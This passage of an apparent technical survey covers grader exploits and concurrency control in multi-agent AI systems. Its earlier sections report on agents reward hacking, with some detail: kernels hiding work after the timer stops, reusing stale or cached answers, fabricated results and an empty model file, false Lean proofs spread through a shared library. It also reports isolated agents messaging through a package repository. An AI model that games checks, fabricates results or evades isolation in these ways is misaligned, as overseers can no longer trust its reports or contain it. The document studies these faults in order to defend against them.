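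*CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a model to write faster GPU code, ran into this problem early in training. Of 250 generated programs, 82 ran work on extra queues that the timer did not wait for, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. Training rewarded measured speed, so it reinforced any code that stopped the clock early. Using several queues is also an ordinary way to speed up GPU code, so intention is a poor test of whether a kernel is cheating. The project concluded that prompting alone would not solve the problem and changed the measurement so that the end marker waits for every queue the kernel has created.

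*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later GPU benchmark, found variants of the same fault. Some kernels handed the calculation to a background thread and returned immediately. Others returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the grader compared the answers, after the clock had stopped. All of these cases depended on delay, because a grader that waits for the work to finish measures the true time.

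### Answers left in memory

The second KernelBench fault is a stale read by the grader. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did nothing and still passed, because the grader read their answers from memory that still held the reference program's correct answer.

*Kevin* (2025), another project that trained a model on KernelBench, explains how this could happen. The grader ran the reference program immediately before the kernel, and the kernel's output reused the memory that held the reference output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer would pass because the rest of the reference output was still in memory. The project fixed this by running the kernel first, before there was a correct answer in memory to reuse.

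Changing the order can create a different fault. If the kernel runs first and overwrites its inputs, for example with zeros, the reference program uses the altered inputs and the two answers agree. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a list of published exploits. The new order is safe only if each program gets its own copy of the inputs.

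A kernel can also save its own answers. *SOL-ExecBench* reports that agents wrote kernels that did the calculation once, during the correctness check, and returned the saved answer in every timed run. The saved answer was still correct because the inputs hadn't changed. Waiting longer wouldn't expose this, so it is not really a delay. The grader has to change the inputs so that the saved answer is wrong, or make that answer impossible to find.

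### What a repaired grader checks

No single project introduced all of the repairs, but together they cover the known faults of this kind:

| Fault | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| Work in a second queue or background thread | Wait for all queues before stopping the clock, or forbid extra queues and monitor the number of threads |
| Answer calculated only during the comparison | Require a complete, ordinary array before stopping the clock |
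| Reference answer left in memory | Run the kernel first, or run the two programs in separate processes |
| Answer saved from an earlier run | Use fresh inputs and new memory addresses, and check correctness several times with random inputs |
| Inputs altered before the reference program runs | Give each program its own copy |

Some of these repairs restrict honest work. *SOL-ExecBench* forbids extra queues altogether, which it says may prevent kernels from matching everything its own baseline does. It accepts this limit because the large calculations it tests usually gain little from extra queues.

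Another check compares a kernel's measured time with the fastest time the hardware allows, which can expose a false result whatever method produced it. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. So no kernel can finish in less than about 0.14 milliseconds, and Scaling Intelligence Lab advises treating any faster result as an error. The check catches only impossible times, so a kernel that falsely appears twice as fast may well pass.

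*SOL-ExecBench* builds the same limit into its score. If T_k is the kernel's time, T_b the baseline's and T_SOL the hardware limit, the score is

1 / (1 + (T_k - T_SOL) / (T_b - T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a kernel that really takes 75 scores 0.67. A false time can score at most 1 without triggering a review, whereas a plain speedup ratio has no maximum, so one absurdly short time can dominate an average.

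The most thorough fix is to time a task that depends on the kernel's work. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a running language-model service and measures how long the service takes to produce its first token and each later one. Work hidden in another queue or process either slows the service or makes its output wrong.

None of this stops exploits unrelated to timing. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5.5 kernel for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel returned them unchanged and recorded a 374-fold speedup. A perfectly synchronized grader would have accepted it too. The fix was to also test each kernel on other inputs, including negative ones. With those tests and a faster reference program, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times the reference speed to 0.88.

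### What the benchmark audit counted

Zhong and colleagues tested how easily agents can cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told three models to look for ways to pass each task's tests without solving the task, and didn't let them read the tests. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Because the models were told to cheat, this result measures how many tasks are open to cheating, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

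*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly different numbers for the resulting dataset, 331 tasks out of 1,860. This smaller total leaves out 108 tasks that appear in more than one benchmark. Since the 323 also excludes duplicates, 17% is the better figure for the audit.

Neither the audit's main results nor the dataset's classification shows how many of these tasks involve timing. The closest category covers tampering with timers, counters or scoring, and includes 236 of the 3,632 successful cheats (6.5%). Tampering with a timer is different from finishing after it stops, and some timing exploits may be in other categories, so 6.5% is neither an estimate of the share of cheats that exploit timing nor an upper limit on it. The audit shows that weak graders are common, but not how many of them better synchronization would fix.

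Zhong and colleagues collected 15 published ways to cheat on KernelBench. Three let the clock stop early, two return a leftover or saved answer, and two change inputs or settings that the reference program then uses. These seven depend on unfinished work or shared state, but the count doesn't show how often agents use each one.

They also tested eight published exploits on 77 command-line tasks. In the most successful one, the agent leaves a process running after its turn ends, and the process replaces the tests when the grader brings them in. This is a TOCTOU weakness, because grading relies on the assumption that the agent has stopped. People devised this exploit, and a model instructed to use it succeeded in 87% of attempts. After an automated effort to strengthen the tests, it still succeeded in 73%, more often than any of the other seven. Moving the agent's output to a clean machine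 before grading should remove the weakness, but this is hard when the task is to set up a running service.

The automated effort had three language-model agents. One looked for exploits, one changed the grader to block them, and one checked that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, a fixed reference solution replaced the third agent. The success rate of known exploits fell from 62% to zero, counting only those that reported at least a 12-fold speedup. But the final grader also rejected every honest kernel that the two test models wrote. The reference solution hadn't revealed this problem because it didn't use the standard method for loading custom GPU code. A further repair raised the pass rate for honest kernels to 98% for one model and 92% for the other. It removed, among other things, a defence that ran each measurement in a new thread to guard against background threads.

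Live competitions show how often people and their agents try to cheat when they can read the grader's code. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that cheating submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998 after they added several layers of checks. The figures cover every kind of exploit but count only the cheating that the organisers recognised, so part of the fall could reflect a move to exploits that the checks missed.

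### Markers that say the work is done

Outside GPU benchmarks, a grader often relies on a file or status flag as evidence that an earlier step is complete. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested single agents on multi-step tasks. In one task, the agent had to prepare data, then train and evaluate a model. The checker looked for three accuracy figures and a model file, but never opened the file. One agent read the checker's code, made up plausible figures and saved an empty model file.

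Although this looks like the early clock, waiting would not have helped, because the agent was never going to train the model. Thaman's grader exposed the fabrication by recalculating results from the earlier steps' output. In a system with several agents, a false completion marker also misleads the agent responsible for the next step. An assessor should therefore find out whether a marker is early, which a lock or a wait fixes, or false, which requires checking the work itself.

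### An accepted cheat in a shared library

In the second route, other agents learn from what the grader accepts. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) describes an example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted.

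The agents proved 37 conjectures honestly in the first hour. Then one of them got stuck and found that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, which could make a conjecture trivially true without changing its text. Agents who browsed the library for useful techniques found these false proofs, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Within 27 minutes of the first discovery, the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

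| Group | Share of agents |
| --- | --- |
| Cheated and dismissed the rules | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it. Some of the agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without consequences, and one concluded that the warning was a bluff. The rules also rewarded speed, because the first agent to submit an accepted proof for a problem kept that problem permanently. A small group could therefore claim all the remaining problems while most agents were still working on honest proofs.

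The objectors audited the library, warned others directly and on the public board, and asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. They could not withdraw a false proof or reopen a problem, so they could only try to persuade others. Most of the swarm never noticed the cheating.

The grader would have accepted the first false proof even without a delay, but delay did affect how many problems were lost to cheating. The run lost 34 problems in 27 minutes. At an even pace, an organiser who shut down the library after ten minutes would have saved about 21 of them. In this run, though, there was no correction to speed up, because nobody with the power to make one was watching.

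The DeepMind researchers don't think better graders are enough, since agents can find flaws faster than people can fix them. They also oppose cutting off communication between agents, because the objectors discovered the fraud through the same library that spread it. Separating agents may not work either. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages through an internal package repository and joined in an attack on Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, which investigated the incident. The inventory of shared state should therefore include every service that agents can write to, whether or not anyone intended it as a channel.

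An accepted cheat can also influence decisions the system bases on its scores. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that a cheat can lead the system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat, and can survive selection among candidate solutions. A correction has to cover these decisions as well as the library entry.

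### Copying a cheat after its rejection

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how cheating spreads, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The agents got programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault.

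In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The grader labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. These are results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
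| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed it | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The 94% comes from teams in which cheating arose on its own, and agents who came across a cheat there might have differed in other ways from those who didn't. But Vaid also planted the same cheat in the records of randomly chosen agents and got almost the same result, 96%.

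The audit note said that the cheater had been penalised, but it lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. In the last row, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated. When Vaid used fixed labels instead of a reviewer, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. Vaid does not explain why the reviewer's rejections worked better.

Vaid considers two reasons for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted label as permission, which fits the difference that labels made. They also learn a method from the code, whatever its label, and here that method was the only way to pass. The second reason explains why rejecting the code does so little to prevent copying. It also suggests that copying rates would be lower on tasks that agents can pass honestly. In DeepMind's swarm, too, the cheating began when an agent got stuck.

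Cheating spread more slowly through a larger group. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

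The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an older Claude model copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An assessor should therefore test the models in use and show them their teammates' graded work, because tests of agents working alone would miss nearly all of the cheating in the table.

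### Whether faster correction would be enough

Vaid's results count against the idea that an accepted cheat spreads because other agents act before they learn it was wrong, so telling them sooner may not solve the problem. The agents who read the audit note had current information, and 68% of them cheated anyway. Those who saw the AI reviewer's rejections had almost never seen the cheat labelled as accepted, so they had little false approval to correct, yet they cheated about five times as often as agents working alone.

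None of the 17 experiments varied the delay. In the networks, every agent always saw work that was one round old. Vaid writes that warnings worked before the system accepted a cheat and largely failed afterwards, but the experiment behind this claim compared labels rather than the timing of warnings. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted and 20% if it had no label. A warning might well work better before acceptance for this reason, though nobody has tested this directly.

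A rough calculation shows when speed would matter. Suppose k agents read each cheat, and reading it raises each one's probability of cheating by p. Each cheat then leads to k × p further cheats on average, and cheating grows at first if that product is above 1. In Vaid's experiments, p was about 0.9 for an accepted cheat, so two readers are enough for cheating to grow. It was about 0.3 for a cheat the reviewer rejected, so four readers are enough. In a library with 100 readers, p would have to be below 0.01 to prevent this growth, and no label in these experiments brought p close to that level.

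Changing a label lowers p but leaves the cheat where new readers can find it. Removing the entry limits k to those who read it before the removal. If agents open a new entry at a rate of r per minute, removal has to happen within

1 / (r × p)

minutes to keep the product below 1. With one reader every two minutes and p at 0.9, that is about 2.2 minutes. Faster correction can therefore help a good deal if it takes the cheat out of view. The calculation ignores agents who see several cheats or share the same neighbours, and Vaid leaves the question of whether removal stops the spread to future research.

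Removing a cheat from the record also doesn't undo its effect on agents that have already read it. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents may therefore remove most of the effect, provided their notes don't contain the cheating method, but some notes in DeepMind's swarm did contain it.

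Objectors would be more useful if they could suspend an entry until someone reviewed it, instead of only posting a warning. But agents competing for credit could use this power to block honest rivals, so a suspension should expire or require a second agent's agreement.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A stricter rule would keep the work out of the shared record until then, so that other agents would never read a cheat that the tests catch. This would also delay honest results, so teammates would work from an older record for longer. The hidden tests also have to check for something the first grader missed. In DeepMind's swarm, running the same check again would have accepted the same false proofs.

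## Choosing a concurrency control and counting its cost

Concurrency control fixes faults that come from timing, such as lost updates and overspent budgets, but not other faults, such as a grader that accepts false proofs. Every method either limits what agents can do at the same time or makes them redo work. Agents wait longer or repeat more work than ordinary database programs do, because an agent may think for minutes between reading a value and acting on it.

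### The options, from most to least restrictive

*Running agents one at a time* gives up the most concurrency. Each agent finishes before the next one starts, so their reads and writes can't interleave and the result is serializable. Lyu and colleagues point out that the next agent must start either with the latest information or with an empty context, so that it has to read everything again. An agent that keeps old values can act on a stale read even when no other agent is running. Taking turns also doesn't stop a single agent's tool calls from completing in the wrong order.

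*Locking* lets agents run together until they need the same item. In the standard form, two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps them all until it finishes. This prevents lost updates and stale generation. It prevents the canary fault only if a lock also covers the set of deployments, so that one agent can't add to the set while another is relying on it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomix* that a lock held for one tool call leaves the item unprotected between reading and writing, while a lock on a whole workflow delays unrelated work.

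Two agents can also deadlock. If both have read an item and then try to write to it, each waits for the other to release its shared lock. The system has to pick one agent, undo its writes and restart it, but can't recall any email that agent has sent. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with locks, a deadlock after about 16 seconds forced one agent to start over. The run produced the correct result but took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran in turn.

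*Optimistic validation* uses no locks. Each agent writes its changes to a private buffer, and when it finishes, the system checks whether anyone else has changed the data the agent read. If not, the system installs the changes together. Otherwise it discards them and the agent tries again. This prevents the same anomalies as locking, provided the check covers sets as well as single items. The canary case took 63.7 seconds with optimistic validation, because the system discarded about 32 seconds of one agent's work. Buffering is also difficult on a live cluster, because many actions have no effect until they change the cluster, and the agent needs to see that effect before it can continue.

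*Snapshot isolation* gives each agent a consistent version of the data as of the moment it starts, so it never has to wait to read while other agents write newer versions. In its usual database form, the system rejects an agent's commit only if another agent has since changed an item that the first also wants to write. This prevents lost updates but would not have prevented the canary fault, because the two agents wrote to different deployments.

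A consistent snapshot doesn't prevent stale generation either. Khan shows this with a history of two operations, in which an agent reads a correct snapshot and commits after another agent has changed the data. The system has to check reads too. Khan's version does this only for operations that write something, and 3% of sessions in the support pipeline still contained a stale generation. In these sessions, the reporter rewrote the ticket after the triager read it but before the triager finished. The triager wrote nothing, so the system never checked its reads. A stricter form, serializable snapshot isolation, also checks operations that only read.

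*Separate copies* postpone conflicts until the agents have finished. Each agent works on its own copy, such as a Git branch, and the system merges the copies afterwards. Git reports a conflict when two agents have edited the same lines, but not when one renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer usually can't repair such a merge, because it has to guess each agent's intentions from the combined code. The system usually can't copy a production database or a running cluster.

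*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) suggests choosing the type of isolation according to how the agents' tasks are related. Agents with unrelated tasks get exclusive resources, and agents building one product get branches that they synchronize periodically. Agents trying rival solutions get separate virtual environments, and the system keeps only the best result. The full system scored 10.6% higher than existing agents, but it includes several other changes, so this figure doesn't show how much the choice of isolation contributed.

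*Compensating actions*, also called sagas, let every action take effect immediately. Each action has an inverse, and if a later step fails, the system runs the inverses in reverse order. Agents hardly ever wait, but they can act on a result that is later withdrawn, a failure called the causal cascade. Preventing it requires recording which agents read which results and undoing the dependent work as well. Khan built a runtime that does this, and it removed the dependent result in all 120 sessions in which a supervisor withdrew a plan.

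*Updates that commute* give the same result in any order, so they need no waiting or retries. The simplest case is adding items to a set, since two copies can always merge by combining their members. Data types built this way, called conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), prevent lost updates and bring differing copies back into agreement. But Yang and colleagues warn that agreement between copies is not the same as correctness. Two agents can end up with identical records after one of them has acted on an old value.

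### Actions that nobody can take back

An inverse often undoes an action only approximately. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the airline refunds the reservation, but the hotel keeps a cancellation fee and the email has already been sent.

The Atomix system sorts actions by whether they can be reversed and whether they can be delayed. It makes bookings immediately, with a cancellation ready. It queues emails and transfers and notifies the agent, then releases them once the agent's list of reads and writes is complete and no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. In an email test, it blocked all 500 invalid emails and sent all 500 valid ones.

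This works only if someone has labelled the actions correctly, because a transfer mislabelled as reversible is sent immediately. Waiting also leaves the agent without the real outcome, which is awkward if its next step depends on whether the payment succeeded. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) applies a similar approach to a whole task, checking the combined flow of actions before releasing any external effect.

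An assessor can't assume that a system has any of these controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### A hierarchy of guarantees

Khan arranges protections in five levels. Each level keeps the protections of the levels before it:

| Level | Added protection | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
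| L0 | None | Agents write without checks |
| L1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check of the agent's reads before it commits |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Undo work that depended on a withdrawn result |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Release effects in the order the agent issued them |
| L4 | Phantom tool | Recheck the planned tool, or keep the version the agent saw |

The order is partly a matter of convenience, and Khan notes that 23 other orders would be equally valid. A team whose administrators often withdraw tools could add the L4 check without building L2 or L3 first.

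Computer-checked proofs cover all five levels, but Khan has run only L1 and L2 with live agents. For L3, Khan ran the calls from the LangGraph reordering test strictly in sequence. No effects occurred out of order, but this took longer than running the calls in parallel.

### When agents can skip coordination

The CALM theorem identifies the programs that need no coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if, for any input sets S and T,

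S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T)

A program is monotonic if new information can add to its output but never remove anything from it. The theorem states that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A consistent implementation produces the same final output whatever order its messages arrive in.

They illustrate this with two jobs that look almost the same. In the first, several machines look for deadlocks by sharing what they know about which programs are waiting for which. Once a machine finds a circle of waiting programs, no further report can make that finding wrong. In the second, the machines look for unused memory. A machine that knows of no reference to an object can't safely delete it until it has heard from every other machine, because any of them may hold one. Among agents, "this test failed" can be concluded without coordination, while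 "nobody has claimed this task" requires it.

Sometimes a redesign makes more operations safe without coordination. For example, an online shopping cart can record deletions in a second growing list, so that additions and deletions can arrive in any order. Checkout is still a problem, because a copy of the cart may receive the checkout message before the last few changes. One solution is to include a list of all the additions and deletions in that message, so that each copy can wait until it has received them all.

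Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to a travel-planning experiment in which agents shared a notebook. With the notebook and an orchestrator that directed the conversation, they passed 25% of tasks, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no locks because agents only added to it. This is right about the notebook, which is monotonic, but the theorem applies to the whole program. Choosing a hotel isn't monotonic, because an agent working from a half-filled notebook may pick one that the next entry rules out.

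*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result to programs that can have several acceptable outputs, which suits language models better. Coordination is necessary where a program makes a commitment, Hellerstein's term for an irrevocable decision that rules out an outcome that was still possible. In an election with three voters, announcing the winner is safe once two ballots name the same candidate. If two candidates have one ballot each, "no majority yet" is safe as an interim report, but announcing it as the final result means closing the polls, which is a commitment. In an agent system, merges, payments and the award of jobs are the places to look for commitments.

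### How CoAgent works

Unlike locking and optimistic validation, Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent framework assumes that an agent can tell whether a conflict matters. The framework tells an agent what has changed and lets the agent decide what to repair.

Notifications alone would not be enough. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If each agent recalculates its value whenever it hears about the other's change, both values go to 4, then 2, then 1, and the agents never finish.

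CoAgent prevents this by fixing an order when the agents start. Each agent is notified only of changes made by agents earlier in the order. If the agent responsible for x comes first, it sets x to 4 and is done. The other agent may already have set y to 4 using the old x, but it changes y to 2 when it is notified of the new x. Running the two agents in turn would have given the same result.

Reads follow this order too, so an agent sees changes by earlier agents but not by later ones, even if a later agent has already changed the live system. The framework keeps old copies or recorded results to serve these reads. Where it can't, it temporarily undoes the later changes, performs the read, and notifies the agents whose work it undid.

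Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent's write to the same item, the framework undoes the later write, applies the earlier one and then reapplies the later one, without calling a model. It can skip this when the later write simply replaced the value, since the result would be the same.

Before acting, every tool saves the data needed to undo its action. For example, a tool that deletes a database copies it first. External mail and payments cannot be undone, so the framework holds them until every earlier agent has committed its work.

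In the canary case, the agent repairing the cluster came first. When it changed geo's image at 15.7 seconds, the framework notified the agent preparing the canary. That agent reread the image, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command. The run took 32.8 seconds and left the cluster in the right state.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable under three assumptions. First, each agent must be able to do its task correctly when working alone. Second, it must use only tools that declare what they read and write, and must read its notifications before acting again. Third, it must judge correctly whether a change affects its plan and repair exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

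The tools take work to build, because an ordinary command line doesn't declare what it reads and writes. Lyu and colleagues have another agent build them on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster-management tasks, and agents using them passed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a plain command line.

### The ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with the alternatives on their ten pairs of conflicting tasks, five from a simulated office and five from a live cluster. They ran each pair ten times per method with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model:

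| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent at a time | 1 | 1 | Reference for correctness |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | 13% of trials correct |
| Locking | 1.04 | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Correctness within 5% of serial |

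CoAgent saved about 86% as much time as running without coordination, and nearly all its results were correct. Locking saved almost no time, and optimistic validation was slower than taking turns.

The comparison puts the older methods at somewhat of a disadvantage, because after a deadlock or a failed validation, the losing agent restarted its whole task without being told which value had changed. Yang and colleagues recommend explaining a conflict to the agent that has to retry. Optimistic validation might have done much better with such an explanation, or with a check after each step instead of each task, but the experiment includes neither.

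CoAgent's errors came from agents misjudging whether a notification mattered, which happened in 5 of 100 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. Longer runs would give agents more chances to make a mistake. If an agent had a 5% chance of error on each of 20 independent occasions, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. A stronger model may do better, as the researchers expect.

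### Agents that gain from ignoring a notification

CoAgent relies on agents being honest as well as competent. Suppose an agent is about to buy something from a shared budget when it receives a notification that another agent has spent most of the money. Repairing its plan means giving up the purchase. If its reward depends on completing purchases, it does better by treating the notification as irrelevant, and the log would look the same as if it had made an honest mistake.

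The 5% error rate doesn't predict how such an agent would behave, because neither agent in the ten workloads had anything to gain by ignoring a conflict. An agent with its own interests could ignore only the notifications that went against them and handle the rest properly, so its average error rate might stay low while it won every conflict that mattered to it. The framework would still put writes in the right order, but that doesn't help when an agent has knowingly based a write on an old value.

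Agents would also have a reason to compete for early places in the fixed order, since those near the front never have to revise their work for those behind them. An agent that never finishes would hold up every later agent's payments. Assigning places at random and setting a time limit would reduce both problems, much as batch auctions and commit-reveal schemes make speed less valuable in a market.

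Khan also assumes that no agent is adversarial. Mohammadi and colleagues trust the agent less, letting it choose the tool calls but having separate software control when those calls become final. This is safer for money and permissions. Notifications suit work in which a wrong judgement does little harm or another check will catch it.

### Why Khan's costs look so much lower

Khan disputes the common view that classical concurrency control is prohibitively expensive for agents. Snapshot isolation with checked reads added about 8% to token use on one workload, where a planner finishes before an executor starts. Locking had no detectable effect on cost in two of three workloads. In the third, the support pipeline, it multiplied the cost by 1.6 with GPT-4o and by 2.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan rounds the higher figure up to a limit of 2.3.

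The overhead is low partly because the agents didn't redo the work they lost. In the workload with an editor and a reviewer, locking and snapshot isolation both discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. Snapshot isolation added no overhead there, but the users would not have received their review. Lyu and colleagues made the agents retry and counted a trial as a failure after five consecutive aborts.

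The 8% also comes from a test that gave each commit a preset 5% chance of aborting, so it measures the overhead from that abort rate, not from the workload's own conflicts.

A later experiment of Khan's gives a better basis for comparison. Between 2 and 16 agents competed for the same items, and the token count included every repeated attempt. The extra tokens followed a straight line:

extra tokens = 0.1% + 108% × abort rate

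Each abort therefore added about one repeated generation. The overhead stayed below 15% when at most 14% of operations aborted. At an abort rate of 50%, it would be 54%.

Lyu and colleagues measured 0.95 aborts per trial with two agents, or about 0.48 per agent. If each agent's task counts as one operation, Khan's line predicts 51% more tokens, while Lyu and colleagues measured 83% more. By this comparison, contention accounts for about three fifths of their extra tokens. Much of the rest probably arises because an abort in their experiment repeats a whole task, including its searches through the cluster, while an abort in Khan's repeats one generation. The models and tasks also differ, so the split is approximate.

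The two studies' results on locking are more similar than their headline figures suggest. In Khan's contention experiment, locking used no extra tokens but made agents wait, and the estimated running time grew several-fold with 16 agents. Locking saved almost no time in Lyu and colleagues' study either.

An assessor can estimate the cost of optimistic validation from the system's own logs. If other agents write at rate λ and an attempt takes time w, the attempt succeeds with probability e^(-λw), so an agent needs e^(λw) attempts on average:

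| Length of attempt | One conflicting write every 10 minutes | One every minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 1.02 attempts | 1.2 attempts |
| 1 minute | 1.1 attempts | 2.7 attempts |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 attempts | 148 attempts |

Retrying adds little work in most of the cases in the table but is impractical in one corner of it. Splitting a five-minute task into steps that the system can check separately may therefore save more work than changing the concurrency control method.

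### A shared code repository

Suppose ten agents work on one repository, and each task takes an agent an hour. Agents read many of the repository's files, so locks would block most of the team. Restarting a task whenever another agent merged would be worse, because the other nine agents make nine merges an hour, and the chance of an hour passing without a merge is about 1 in 8,000.

Code is easy to copy and most mistakes in it are reversible, so separate branches are the natural choice. Each agent works on its own branch and joins a queue when it finishes. The queue takes one branch at a time, combines it with the current main version, runs the tests on the result, and merges it only if they pass. If the tests take two minutes, ten merges an hour keep the queue busy for 20 minutes. Only this testing and merging happens one branch at a time, and the agents otherwise work in parallel. The CAID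 results cited by Yang and colleagues support this choice, because isolated copies outperformed a shared workspace.

The tests would catch the renamed function, but not a conflict that no test covers. To reduce that risk, the system can record which files each agent read and, before the agent joins the queue, tell it which of those files have changed. The agent can then repair its own work while it still has its plan in context. A cooperative agent has little reason to ignore this message, and the tests provide some protection if it does. Publishing a package or deploying the program should wait until after the merge.

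### A shared payment account

When several agents can spend from one account, two payments can each be valid alone but overdraw the account together, as with the two $99 withdrawals. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) gives a general test called invariant confluence. Operations can safely run without coordination if merging the valid states they produce always gives another valid state. If the only rule is that the balance must not fall below zero, deposits pass this test and payments fail it.

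Spending therefore needs coordination, but only briefly. The agent decides what to pay without holding a lock. The database then checks the available balance and reserves the money in a single transaction, at an isolation level that stops two transactions from reserving the same money. This transaction should also check any other condition the payment depends on, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid. Pre-execution validation would be less safe here because it checks and acts in separate steps, and the balance or invoice could change between them.

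If 256 requests arrive together and each reservation takes 10 milliseconds, the last agent waits less than three seconds. If each agent instead held a lock through 30 seconds of reasoning, the last would wait more than two hours.

After the reservation, the payment service sends the money. The request should carry a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, so that the service recognises a repeated request and doesn't pay twice. If the service reports a failure, the database releases the reservation. If the request times out, the reservation must remain until the service confirms what happened, because the payment may have gone through.

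Compensation is a poor substitute for this check because a refund depends on the recipient's cooperation and may incur a fee. Notifications can't replace it either, because the agent that has to give up its payment gains by ignoring them.

If even a short queue is too slow, the owner can divide the money in advance. With $1,000 and ten agents, each gets a limit of $100 and can spend it without consulting the others, and the total can't exceed $1,000. But an agent with a $150 bill has to wait for a transfer between limits, even if the other nine have spent nothing. That transfer needs the same kind of transaction as a payment from the shared account.

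## Testing whether the gap is closed

Most tests run one agent at a time, so no other agent can change a value between the tested agent's read and its write. Yang and colleagues note that benchmarks for multi-agent systems mostly don't cover concurrency failures either. Lyu and colleagues built their conflicting pairs by hand because none of the tasks in the two test suites they drew on competed for the same object. Asking the agents whether they succeeded doesn't help, since both agents on the Kubernetes cluster reported success.

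Tests that run several agents together can still miss a rare ordering. If the ordering occurs in 1% of runs, 100 test runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Tests that replace the model with instant canned replies make the fault even rarer, because they shrink the staleness window from seconds or minutes to milliseconds.

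An assessor can infer a bad ordering from a log, search for one in a small model of the system, or force one in a live test, rather than wait for one to happen.

### Inferring bad orderings from a log

Warszawski and Bailis found the faults in online shops with a method called Abstract Anomaly Detection (2AD). The tester uses the application normally, even one request at a time, and logs the database operations. 2AD then determines whether the same requests, running concurrently, could produce a result that is impossible when they run one after another.

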